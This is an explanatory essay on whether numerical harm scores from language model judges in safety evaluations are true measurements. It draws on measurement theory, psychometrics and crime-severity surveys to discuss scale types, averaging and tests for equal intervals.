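# Are Numerical Harm Scores from Language Model Judges Genuine Measurements?

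## What a harm score is and how a language model produces one

A harm score is a number for how harmful a piece of text is. In safety tests of large language models, the text is usually a model's response or a transcript of its longer behaviour, and the scorer is often a second language model, called a judge. Judges are popular because human readers cost more and cannot keep up with the volume. They are common in red teaming, where testers try to get a model to produce harmful output. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 35 used language model judges, 21 reported harm scores and 23 did not define harm. Developers also use such scores to compare whole models. Anthropic, for instance, has published mean judge scores from 0.0 to 1.0 for its own models and those of competitors. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*,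 Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that the adoption of judges has outpaced scrutiny of how well they work.

Suppose a judge receives a chatbot's response with the instruction "Rate how harmful this response is, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (extremely harmful). Reply in the form harm: number." The judge replies "harm: 0.7". Software can store that number, average it with others and compare it with a limit, just as it could with a length of 0.7 metres. The length is a quantity in a unit that anyone can look up, but it is unclear what the judge's 0.7 is a quantity of.

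### How the number comes about

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that may be a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, it computes a raw output, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

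A decimal takes several of these rounds. Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, who rate steps of mathematical proofs, give the example of 3.8, which a model writes as 3, then a point, then 8. For 3.85, some tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) keep 85 together and others split it into 8 and 5. The judge's 0.7 is normally three tokens as well, and its probability is a product:

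$$P(0.7) = P(0) \times P(\,.\mid 0) \times P(7 \mid 0.)$$

On a scale from 0 to 1, the first digit carries almost no information because every score below 1 starts with 0. The token after the decimal point determines whether a text gets 0.2 or 0.7. Suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.5 to the digit 7, 0.3 to 8 and 0.2 to 2. If the software always takes the most probable token, the score is 0.7 on every run and doesn't show that 2 had a one-in-five chance. If the software samples from these probabilities, the same judge will give the same text 0.2 in about one run out of five.

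Model families also split whole numbers into tokens differently. Qwen models give each digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026, *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*). A method that assumes the wrong split can record the wrong score. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a check on a Qwen judge that rated the coherence of texts from 0 to 100. One way of reading its scores used only the probabilities of the first token, assuming it held the whole number. That token held a single digit, so a score of 85 would have been recorded as 8, with no error message.

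The order of a judge's output also matters. The harm judge in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) returns a score from 1 to 5, then a confidence value, then a brief rationale. Because a model writes from left to right, the rationale cannot have influenced the score unless the model reasoned about the text before answering.

The marks on a thermometer are almost evenly spaced because each additional degree expands the liquid enough to raise the column by nearly the same length. A judge's scores have no comparable physical basis for their spacing. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that models learn their internal representations of number tokens independently of the values the tokens denote, and that the usual training objective treats these tokens as unrelated classes. If the right digit is 7, the objective penalizes probability misplaced on 6 as much as probability misplaced on 1. Models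 do pick up a sense of magnitude from the way people use numbers in text, and a judge may well put its scores in a sensible order, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees that the scores are equally spaced.

A trained classifier lies between the two. Its developers fit it to examples that people have labelled, and it then computes a score directly from the text, without writing any digits. The best-known case is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that rates the toxicity of comments from 0 to 1. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives its last day as December 31, 2026. Users disagree about what the number means. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) takes a score of 0.7 to mean that 7 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reject that reading in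 *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. They say the score does not match prevalence, severity or agreement among annotators, partly because Jigsaw normalised it on a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real stream of comments. The "7 out of 10" reading may be wrong, but someone could check it by asking ten people, whereas the invented prompt above gives no such way to check its 0.7.

A number that the judge writes in its answer is called a verbalized score. Researchers with access to the token probabilities can instead compute a probability-weighted score, which is the average of all possible scores, each weighted by its probability. With the invented figures above, that gives 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.63. They can also ask a yes-or-no question and divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses this method to score whether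 a piece of reasoning is correct. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the more harmful of two texts, and a statistical model converts many such choices into positions on a scale. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) compared verbalized scores, probability-weighted scores and pairwise comparisons on political texts.

### Four things the number may mean

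A harm score needs a construct, the property it is supposed to reflect, however the score is produced. "How harmful" could refer to at least four properties, and one short example can show how they differ. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a leaflet persuading elderly neighbours to stop taking their heart tablets. The chatbot answers: "I won't write that. Your neighbours should talk to their doctor, although a week without the tablets does nobody any harm."

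If the score measures the severity of the consequences, the text might deserve 0.9, because stopping some heart drugs abruptly can kill. According to Microsoft's *Harm categories* documentation, its content filter's levels from 0 to 7 are meant to indicate "the severity of the consequences of showing the flagged content".

A harm score can be read as the probability that the text is harmful. Few readers will act on a passing remark in a refusal, so that probability might be 0.3. This reading is also ambiguous, because the probability may be the chance that damage follows or the chance that a reader would call the text harmful. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) uses the chance of damage to a particular user. Its judge rates that likelihood from 1 to 7 and rates severity on a separate seven-point scale.

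*Degree of compliance with a harmful request.* The chatbot refused to write the leaflet, so its score would be 0.1 at most. A rubric reproduced in *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) measures compliance this way, giving 1 to a response that declines and 5 to one that fulfils the prohibited request without any deviation. A complete but useless answer could earn a 5 on such a scale, while the dangerous aside about the tablets might barely raise the score.

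*The judge's confidence.* The judge has no information about which tablets the neighbours take, so its confidence in whatever rating it gives may be no more than 0.5. Confidence and probability are easy to confuse because they coincide for a yes-or-no question. For example, the category scores in OpenAI's moderation service express the model's confidence that a text contains content of a given kind. They differ for a graded rating, since a judge can be highly confident that a text is only mildly harmful. That is presumably why the judge in *From Constitutions to Control* has to report its confidence in a separate field.

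The numbers 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5 are invented, but each is a defensible reply to the same prompt. That prompt also allows a judge to use one meaning for the leaflet and another for the next text.

Many published rubrics blend the meanings deliberately. The harmfulness grader in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) has to reason about the likelihood of harm, then its severity, and then return one level from 0 to 3. A likely nuisance and an unlikely catastrophe can therefore get the same score. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), which concerns agents that operate computers, uses a scale from 0 to 100 and defines five points on it, called anchors. The anchor at 50 covers both an agent that took some of the harmful actions and one that carried out a less severe variant, so a score of 50 can reflect either limited extent or lower severity. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*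 (2026) objects to the same blending in attack success rates, the share of attempts that an evaluator counts as successful, and recommends reporting compliance, potential harm and the cost of the attack separately.

Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of meaning matters by running eight evaluators, including refusal-phrase matching, trained classifiers and judges, on the same 1,040 responses from two models under one attack. The attack success rates they reported for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One classifier rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable, another rated Llama-3 as more vulnerable, and the human labels showed little difference between the two models. The evaluators disagreed partly because they differed in what they counted as harm. When Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two evaluators flagged it for violence and two others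 treated it as parody. Other disagreements came from errors, such as a classifier flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs. The human labels came from one annotator, so they are a point of comparison but cannot establish which evaluator was right.

### What each use of the number requires

Even if a judge always meant the same thing by a given score, its scores might support very little arithmetic. Statisticians commonly distinguish four kinds of scale, following the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens. On a nominal scale, numbers are only labels, as with bus routes. On an ordinal scale, numbers also give an order, as finishing places in a race do, but they don't show how far apart the runners were. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but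 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero on that scale is just the freezing point of water. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a true zero, meaning none of the quantity, so it makes sense to say that one thing is twice as long or as heavy as another.

| Use of harm scores | Scale it needs |
|---|---|
| Labelling responses by type of harm | Nominal |
| Ranking responses from least to most harmful | Ordinal |
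| Flagging everything above a threshold | Ordinal, with a threshold that keeps its meaning |
| Comparing the average scores of two models | Interval |
| Reporting that training lowered harm by 0.2 | Interval |
| Calling one response twice as harmful as another | Ratio |

The assumption is easiest to overlook when scores are averaged. Microsoft's filter can reduce its eight text levels to four by converting 0 and 1 to 0, 2 and 3 to 2, 4 and 5 to 4, and 6 and 7 to 6. This merges neighbouring levels but never reverses the order of two texts. If one model produces three texts at level 3 and another produces texts at levels 2, 2 and 4, the first has the worse average on the full scale (3 against 2.67), but the second has the worse average on the short scale (2.67 against 2). If the levels convey only order, neither scale gives a more valid comparison of the averages.

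Multiplication asks for more still. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific risks, computes harm as

$$S = H \times R \times \frac{E + N}{8}$$

where $H$ is the severity of the request from 1 to 5, $R$ is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise, and $E$ and $N$ rate from 1 to 4 how executable the response is and how much new risk it adds. The fullest possible answer to a level 2 request scores 2 × 8/8 = 2. An answer with half the maximum for $E$ and $N$, given to a level 4 request, also scores 2. The tie is meaningful only if a level 4 hazard really is twice as severe as a level 2 hazard, and numbering the levels does not make it so.

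A model can also rank texts well but place them at the wrong distances from each other. When Licht and colleagues had models rate the negativity of campaign advertisements, Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B ranked the texts about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.89 against a reference scale built from human comparisons. But Llama's typical error in placing a text on that scale was more than twice as large, at 0.29 against Qwen's 0.13. Either model would therefore be adequate for ranking the advertisements, but the choice matters much more in a study of how far apart they are.

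Which calculations make sense for harm scores depends partly on whether the intervals are equal, meaning that the step from 0.2 to 0.3 represents as much additional harm as the step from 0.8 to 0.9. Averaging or subtracting scores assumes equal intervals.

A threshold of 0.7 is useful only if the scale's anchors are stable, so that 0.7 means the same thing across judges, prompts and time. Classifier scores can shift when the underlying model is updated. OpenAI tells customers that upgrades to its moderation model may force them to recalibrate policies built on its scores. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change, and Hartmann and colleagues cite a rescoring of a standard set of prompts with a later version, in which about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The same rescoring changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity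 benchmark, although the models' outputs had not changed.

The judge with the invented probabilities could have output 0.2, 0.7 or 0.8 for the same text, so a gap of 0.1 between two texts' scores may come only from the random sampling of a digit and not be meaningful.

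## What would make a number a measurement

The division into nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio scales grew out of a dispute over whether human sensation can be measured. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider the question. Its test case was the sone scale of loudness, which Stevens had published with a colleague in 1938, and its 19 members still disagreed when they delivered their final report in 1940. One member argued that a law linking sensation to sound was meaningless until someone explained what it would mean to add two sensations. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) responded with a broader definition, under which anyone who follows a rule in giving numerals to things or events is measuring. He held that the useful question is what kind of scale a given rule produces.

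By that definition, a harm judge measures something if it assigns numbers by a consistent rule. Meeting the definition doesn't mean that it makes sense to average those numbers.

### Permissible transformations

Stevens classified scales by their permissible transformations, which are changes to all the numbers on a scale that leave it as informative as before. For example, multiplying a Celsius temperature by 1.8 and adding 32 gives the Fahrenheit temperature, which contains the same information.

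| Scale | Permissible transformations | A statistic that becomes usable |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Most common category |
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Median |
| Interval | $x' = ax + b$, with $a > 0$ | Mean |
| Ratio | $x' = ax$, with $a > 0$ | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |

A conclusion is safe if it stays true under every permissible transformation. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains that inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so a finding should not depend on which one a researcher used. On an ordinal scale, any rescaling that keeps the order is as legitimate as the original, so a finding should hold under far more than a change of units.

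By Stevens's test, a scale is not an interval scale if squaring or cubing all its values leaves it just as useful for its purpose. If a developer uses harm scores only to pick the ten worst of a thousand responses for human review, squaring the scores doesn't change which ten are picked. A threshold would also flag the same responses if the developer squared it too, so that 0.7 became 0.49.

Rescaling scores can change how their means compare even when it keeps the scores in the same order, as the merged levels of Microsoft's filter showed. Suppose model A gives two responses that score 0.5 and 0.5, and model B gives two that score 0.1 and 0.8. A looks more harmful because its mean is 0.50, against 0.45 for B. Squaring the scores turns A's into 0.25 and 0.25 and B's into 0.01 and 0.64. The responses stay in the same order, but B now looks more harmful because its mean is 0.325, against 0.25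 for A.

The example comes down to two gaps. Write $f$ for the function that converts a score into the actual amount of harm. A is more harmful on average exactly when

$$f(0.5) - f(0.1) > f(0.8) - f(0.5)$$

The step from 0.1 to 0.5 is 0.4 on the score scale, and the step from 0.5 to 0.8 is 0.3. If the second step covers more harm than the first, comparing means gives the wrong answer. A thousand responses in the same proportions would give the same means and the same wrong answer, with more apparent precision. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes this complaint about language model leaderboards, arguing that treating ordinal scores as interval data is a modelling error that more data cannot repair.

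Some comparisons of means are immune to the problem. Let a third model, C, give responses that score 0.3 and 0.9. Its milder response scores above B's milder one, and its worse response scores above B's worse one, so no rescaling that keeps the order can put B ahead. For two sets of equal size it is enough to sort both and compare them place by place. For the general case, let $G_C(x)$ be the share of C's responses that score $x$ or less, and $G_B(x)$ the same share for B. C's mean is higher under every increasing transformation if and only if

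$$G_C(x) \le G_B(x) \text{ for all } x, \text{ with } G_C(x) < G_B(x) \text{ for some } x$$

Economists call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. Models A and B don't meet it. At a score of 0.1 the shares are 0 for A and one half for B, but at 0.5 they are 1 for A and one half for B, so the curves cross. Anyone who has the individual scores can draw these curves. If they don't cross, the dispute about intervals affects how far apart the means are but not which is higher.

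*On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) calls dominance a very strong condition and argues that the usual classification of scales is too restrictive. A researcher who cannot show that intervals are equal may still know something about them, for example that no interval is three or more times as large as any other. Such a scale lies between ordinal and interval. Model A is worse than model B on average if the four tenths of the scale from 0.1 to 0.5 cover more harm in total than the three tenths from 0.5 to 0.8. This is certainly true if every tenth covers less than one and a third times as much harm as any other. Knowing only that every tenth covers less than three times as much harm as any other would not settle the comparison.

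Knowing the direction of the distortion can also help. If equal steps represent less and less additional harm towards the top of the scale, A remains the worse model however strong the effect is. For example, taking square roots of the scores gives means of 0.71 for A and 0.61 for B. The opposite distortion seems at least as likely for harm, since the last tenth of a scale that ends at "extremely harmful" may have to cover both one death and ten thousand. Squaring the scores has this opposite effect, and it can give B the higher mean.

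Larroulet Philippi points out a further difficulty with treating a scale as purely ordinal. A person who expresses beliefs as probabilities cannot express knowing only the order, because any assignment of probabilities already implies something about how unequal the intervals are. The practical lesson is to state what one believes about the intervals and where that belief comes from.

### Earning the numbers

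The representational theory of measurement describes how observations could justify such a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* summarises the idea as a mapping from relations among objects to relations among numbers. For example, a person can check which of two rods is longer by laying them side by side. Laying rods end to end behaves like addition in that neither the order nor the grouping of the rods changes the total. Both "greater than" and "plus" are therefore meaningful for numbers that represent length, because each corresponds to something people can do with rods.

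Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) set out the argument's three stages in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, although they defend a different approach. A researcher starts from relations that hold among the objects, then proves that numbers can mirror those relations (a representation theorem), and finally proves how much freedom remains in choosing the numbers (a uniqueness theorem). For rods, the only freedom left is the choice of unit, so length has a ratio scale. The researcher therefore derives the permissible transformations from evidence instead of simply declaring that a scale is interval.

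A judge that compares texts in pairs can produce an ordinal scale, the lowest rung of this ladder. *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry* (Rizza, 2025) describes a recipe for turning a ranking into numbers, which works for harm as well as for preferences. The first text gets a 1. The second gets 1.5 if the judge finds it more harmful than the first, and 0.5 if less harmful. A third text that falls between them gets the average of the two, and so on. The numbers reproduce the judge's order, but the gap of 0.5 comes from the recipe. If the judge puts text X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, no recipe can produce even an ordinal scale.

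Rizza objects to reading the theory as a set of prohibitions that philosophers impose on working scientists, and counts Larroulet Philippi among those who read it that way. On Rizza's account, the numbers are a code for empirical content, and the theory is a guide to what a user can decode from them. The two positions conflict less over harm scores than in general. Someone who receives the numbers 1 and 1.5 and knows the recipe can recover which text the judge rated more harmful, but would be wrong to infer anything about how much more harmful it is.

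The next level of measurement is harder to reach because texts cannot be combined in a way that adds their harms, as laying rods end to end adds their lengths. Joining two responses into one transcript does not work. Each half of a set of instructions for a weapon may be useless alone while the whole is dangerous, and a second copy of the same instructions adds no harm. Temperatures do not add either, since mixing water at 20 degrees with water at 40 degrees does not give water at 60. Critics of psychology long concluded that a quantity cannot be measured by itself if it cannot be combined in this way.

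### Conjoint measurement

In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that this conclusion was wrong. Their theory of additive conjoint measurement applies when two factors jointly determine a third thing that people can put in order. Researchers can use that order to test whether the factors behave like quantities that add, without physically adding anything.

Suppose harm means the severity of consequences, and we consider two factors, the number of victims and the injury to each. A judge compares nine imaginary incidents and ranks them from 1 (least harmful) to 9 (most harmful).

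| | Bruises | Broken legs | Blindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 victim | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 victims | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 100 victims | 4 | 7 | 9 |

The ranks rise along every row and down every column. If one factor is held fixed, more victims or a worse injury always makes an incident worse. This condition, called single cancellation, shows only that the levels of each factor have an order that doesn't depend on the other factor.

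Double cancellation concerns trade-offs between the factors. In the table, one broken leg is more harmful than ten cases of bruising (rank 3 against 2), and ten blindings are more harmful than a hundred broken legs (8 against 7). Let $v$ stand for the contribution of the number of victims and $s$ for the contribution of the injury. If the contributions add, the two judgments say that

$$v_1 + s_{\text{leg}} > v_{10} + s_{\text{bruise}}$$

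$$v_{10} + s_{\text{blind}} > v_{100} + s_{\text{leg}}$$

Adding the two lines puts $v_{10}$ and $s_{\text{leg}}$ on both sides, where they cancel:

$$v_1 + s_{\text{blind}} > v_{100} + s_{\text{bruise}}$$

A judge whose harm rankings are additive must therefore rank one blinding above a hundred cases of bruising. The judge in the table passes this test, ranking the blinding 6 and the bruising 4. Adding 0, 1 or 2 for the number of victims to 0, 1.5 or 3 for the type of injury gives totals in the same order as all nine of its ranks.

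Another judge might give the same ranks with two swapped, so that a single blinding gets 4 and a hundred cases of bruising get 6. Its ranks still rise along every row and down every column, and each of its judgments looks reasonable in isolation. But it also ranks one broken leg above ten cases of bruising and ten blindings above a hundred broken legs, so it fails double cancellation, and no choice of contributions can reproduce its ranking by addition. This could happen if the judge treated any incident with a hundred victims as a mass casualty event.

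If a ranking passes this and the related conditions, and the factors come in fine enough gradations, the ranking determines a scale except for its zero and unit. Luce and Tukey thus showed how to construct an interval scale from judgments of more and less alone. The test does not require harm to be a sum. A judge that multiplied the number of victims by the severity of the injury would also pass, because logarithms turn a product into a sum.

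Measurement theorists have also worked out what an ordering must look like for more complicated formulas to fit it. Rizza gives the example of an old theory about rats, in which performance on a problem depends on the sum of hunger and the size of the food reward, multiplied by prior learning. The *SciHazard* formula has the same form for any response that is not a refusal. It is therefore a claim about how harm judgments behave, which someone could test with comparisons alone.

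A single pass is weak evidence, though. There are 42 ways to rank nine incidents without ties so that the ranks rise along every row and column, and only 6 of them violate double cancellation. A judge that picked one of the 42 at random would pass six times out of seven. Larger tables are a stricter test, because a table with five levels of each factor contains 100 three-by-three tables, and each of them has to pass. A judge can also fail by chance, because the conditions make no allowance for error and a judge that samples its answers will sometimes reverse a close comparison. A fair test therefore has to repeat each comparison many times.

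### Whether anyone needs to test for quantity

Psychologists assigned numbers to intelligence, attitudes and personality for decades while paying little attention to such conditions. Joel Michell, a persistent critic of this practice, distinguishes two tasks in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997). The scientific task is to show that an attribute is quantitative, and the instrumental task is to build a procedure that estimates its amounts. Prompting a model for a number between 0 and 1 performs only the instrumental task. The scientific task could show that harm can be ranked but has no amounts, in which case no judge, human or artificial, could report the amounts correctly.

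Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, argued that psychometrics, the branch of psychology concerned with tests and scales, accepts that its attributes are quantities without seriously testing this, and ignores the fact that it has not done so. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, partly blames Stevens for this, because his definition allows any rule-governed assignment of numerals to count as measurement. The structure of an attribute determines which transformations of its scores are permissible. Michell therefore also criticises psychologists who used the theory of scales to argue that test scores must form an interval scale because researchers routinely apply linear transformations to them. Researchers can divide a score from 0 to 100 by 100 whether the scale is ordinal or interval, so the division provides no evidence of which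 it is.

Michell would let researchers continue if they said that they are assuming that what they score is a quantity, and that someone will have to investigate this assumption. By that standard, researchers can publish a mean harm score if they state the assumption of equal intervals next to it.

The psychologists Borsboom and Mellenbergh think the charge doesn't apply to most of modern psychometrics. Researchers in their tradition suppose that a hidden quantity, called a latent variable, influences the observed answers. They derive predictions from a model of that influence and reject the model if the answers don't fit. Rasch models, the simplest of these, closely resemble conjoint measurement but allow for error. Borsboom and Mellenbergh concede that the hypothesis of a quantity can't be tested by itself, because the models also assume that there is only one hidden variable and that the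 chance of a given answer rises with it along a curve of a particular shape. But scientists in every field test hypotheses together, and they regularly infer unobservable things from observable effects.

Michell (2004) replied that claims to measure through these models depend entirely on their weakest part, the assumed form of the errors. If a judge comparing two texts picks X over Y on every run, its answers give their order but not the distance between them. If it picks X on 70% of runs, a statistical model such as Bradley–Terry can convert the 70% into a distance, but only by assuming how inconsistency shrinks as the distance grows. All the information about distance therefore comes from the judge's inconsistency. Michell (2008) added that a statistical model's good fit is weak evidence when psychologists have discarded the test questions that fitted badly. This objection is easier to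 meet with language models than with people, because researchers can fix the set of texts in advance and run thousands of comparisons without fatigue affecting the answers. The form of the errors must still be assumed, and different assumptions can give different spacings between texts.

A more radical reply is that the type of scale has no bearing on statistics. Lord (1953), in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, describes a professor who sells numbers for players' shirts from a vending machine. The first-year team complains that its numbers are too low. A statistician finds that the numbers in the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the team's 1,600 numbers have a mean of 50.3. The gap is ten times what chance would typically produce, so someone has probably tampered with the machine. The professor protests that shirt numbers are only labels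 and that nobody may average them. The statistician answers that the calculation doesn't depend on where the numbers came from.

The statistician is right about the machine, and Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009) agree in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*. They point out that the conclusion has nothing to do with the players. The numbers label players, but their mean also indicates how far someone has biased the machine towards low or high numbers, and it works as an interval scale for that bias. So the parable obeys Stevens's rule after all.

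The same distinction applies to harm scores. If a judge's mean score on a fixed set of texts drops from one week to the next by more than chance allows, the raw numbers are enough to show that the judge has changed, whatever kind of scale it uses. A claim that one chatbot does more harm on average than another is about the chatbots, so it needs a scale that represents their harm. Even for monitoring, the mean can miss changes in the judge. Zand Scholten and Borsboom note that if the tamperers had removed all the numbers up to 30 and all those from 70 up, the mean would have stayed about the same. Likewise, a judge could stop using both ends of its scale without much change in its mean.

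Many researchers ask only whether the numbers are useful. Stevens wrote that the means and standard deviations psychologists compute from ordinal scales are, strictly speaking, "illegal", but that there is "a kind of pragmatic sanction" for them because they often lead to fruitful results. The error in these statistics depends on how unequal the scale's intervals are. Zand Scholten and Borsboom report a similar defence from other writers, who found that the forbidden statistics usually agree with the permitted ones.

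The pragmatic view of harm scores is strongest where there is an outcome to predict. Suppose human reviewers remove 2% of the responses that score 0.1, 10% of those that score 0.5 and 60% of those that score 0.8. A developer can then replace each score with its removal rate. The expected removal rate is 10% for model A from the earlier example and 31% for model B. These averages are meaningful because removal rates have a true zero and equal steps. The calculation doesn't assume equal intervals between the original scores, and in this invented case it reverses the ranking given by their means. Prediction can therefore justify averaging the predicted outcome, but not the raw scores unless they are linearly related to it. It is also of little use for harms too rare or too severe for anyone to have collected outcomes.

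### Four tests for a harm judge

These arguments suggest four tests that researchers can run on a judge without first settling what kind of thing harm is.

Changing the range of the scale should change the scores only by a linear rescaling. If three texts score 1, 2 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, they might score 20, 40 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores of 30, 45 and 75 would also be acceptable, since the second gap is still twice the first. Scores of 20, 60 and 80 would not, because the first gap is now larger than the second. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) has a suitable design, with six judges scoring on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The comparison needs many texts because rounding can make a judge appear to fail. A 2 on the 0–5 scale, for example, may cover anything from 1.5 to 2.5. A judge whose scores are unevenly spaced can also pass, because if it picks a number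 from 0 to 5 and multiplies it by 20, its scores will agree perfectly across the two ranges.

A measurement scale needs reference points that keep their meaning. On the Celsius scale, the freezing point of water doesn't move when someone measures a hotter liquid. To test a judge, researchers can choose a few reference texts, score them repeatedly among mild texts and among terrible ones, and do the same with a reworded prompt or after a model update. If a reference text's score moves from 0.5 to 0.7 when it is placed among mild texts, the scale depends on what else is being scored. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which examines judges that rate material about occupations, recommends checking the level of scores separately from their order. Evaluators should report, among other things, the average amount by which the judge scores too high or too low, the full distribution of its scores,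 and how many cases cross the threshold as the threshold moves.

Judged differences in harm should have a consistent order and should add up. To test the order, researchers can ask the judge whether the increase in harm from text P to text Q is larger than the increase from text S to text T, and check that the answers form no cycles. To test addition, they take two series of texts in rising order of harm, P, Q, R and S, T, U. If the step from P to Q is larger than the step from S to T, and the step from Q to R is larger than the step from T to U, then the step from P to R must be larger than the step from S to U. Double cancellation tests a similar structure with two factors, and *Symmetry, direct measurement, and Torgerson's conjecture* (Narens, 2006) gives corresponding conditions for midpoint judgments. Comparing differences tests equal intervals most directly, because it examines the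 gaps between texts without relying on the judge's numbers. If the judge's verbalized scores are interval measurements, the gaps between them should have the same order as the judged differences.

Different methods of getting a score from the same judge should give values that lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. Rank correlation cannot establish this. Scores and their squares have a perfect rank correlation, yet the model with the higher mean score can have the lower mean squared score. Suppose three texts have verbalized scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Positions of −2, 0 and 2 from pairwise comparisons would lie on a straight line when plotted against these scores, but positions of −2, −1 and 2 would not, although the order is the same. Agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than agreement between independent instruments, because all the methods use one model and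 may share its distortions. Disagreement is more informative, because points that lie on a curve show that at least one of the methods does not have equal intervals.

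## Magnitude estimation by people and by models

Stevens built his own scales without any of these tests. He asked people for numbers directly, much as an evaluator asks a judge for a harm score, and accepted the numbers they gave. In his method, magnitude estimation, an experimenter plays a tone and tells a listener to call its loudness 10. The listener then gives other tones numbers in proportion, such as 20 for a tone that seems twice as loud and 5 for one that seems half as loud. Unlike a judge's scores, which run from 0 to 1, these numbers have no upper limit. Because the listener is told to judge ratios, Stevens regarded the result as a ratio scale.

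The experimenter knows the physical intensity of every tone and can plot the listeners' numbers against it. Stevens found that the averages for loudness, brightness and many other sensations roughly follow a power law:

$$\psi = k\varphi^{\beta}$$

Here $\varphi$ is the physical intensity, $\psi$ is the average number people give, $k$ depends on the units, and the exponent $\beta$ sets the shape of the curve. Doubling the intensity doubles the number when the exponent is 1, and the curve flattens as the intensity grows when the exponent is below 1. On the sone scale of loudness, for example, a rise of 10 decibels, which is a tenfold increase in intensity, doubles the loudness. The exponent is therefore about 0.3, because $10^{0.3}$ is about 2. Ten identical machines sound about twice as loud as one, and a hundred sound about four times as loud.

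Stevens checked such exponents with cross-modality matching, in which people adjust one sensation until it seems as strong as another, for instance a light until it seems as bright as a tone is loud. If both senses follow power laws, the matches should follow one too, and its exponent should be the ratio of the other two. The few direct tests support this, as Ellermeier, Kattner and Raum (2021) note in *Cross-modal commutativity of magnitude productions of loudness and brightness*. But the check misses any distortion that affects all of a person's numbers alike. Suppose the true exponents for two senses are 0.6 and 1.2, and people use numbers in a way that halves both, to 0.3 and 0.6. The ratio is 0.5 either way, so the matches would fit the prediction equally well.

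### The seriousness of crimes

Criminologists have applied magnitude estimation to harmful acts since the 1960s. Ordinary crime statistics count offences, so a hundred more pickpocketings raise the crime rate as much as a hundred more murders. In *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964), Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang proposed weighting each offence by its seriousness, and they derived the weights from people's magnitude estimates.

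Wolfgang later directed a far larger study, which the US Bureau of Justice Statistics published in 1985 as *The National Survey of Crime Severity*. In 1977, interviewers told 60,000 adults that stealing a bicycle parked on the street had a seriousness of 10, and asked them to rate other crimes in proportion. Each person rated 25 of the 204 crimes. The researchers combined the answers and expressed them as ratios to the theft of one dollar, which has a score of 1. They interpreted the scores as a ratio scale.

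Five of the crimes differ only in the value of the property stolen from outside a building. A power law with an exponent of about 0.26 approximately fits all five scores.

| Value stolen | Survey score | Power law with exponent 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| $50 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| $100 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| $1,000 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| $10,000 | 10.9 | 11.0 |

A theft of ten times as much money is rated about 1.8 times as serious. Scores also rise less than proportionally with the number of deaths. A bomb in a public building scores 24.5 if it injures nobody, 43.9 if it kills one person and 72.1 if it kills twenty. The increase from one death to twenty implies an exponent of 0.17, or 0.30 after subtracting the 24.5 for the bombing itself. A factory that knowingly pollutes a city's water scores 13.0 with no stated victims, 19.9 with one death and 39.1 with twenty. The same two calculations give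 0.23 and 0.44. The exponent for deaths therefore depends on the crime described and on whether the analyst subtracts the part of the score unrelated to deaths.

These curves give odd results when scores are added or averaged. Two bombings that each kill one person have a combined score of 87.8, more than one bombing that kills twenty. Suppose a safety team used these scores to compare two AI systems. One system contributed to a single bombing with twenty deaths and to one harmless event that scores 0, and the other contributed to two bombings with one death each. Their average scores would be 36 and 44, so the system involved in two deaths would look worse than the one involved in twenty.

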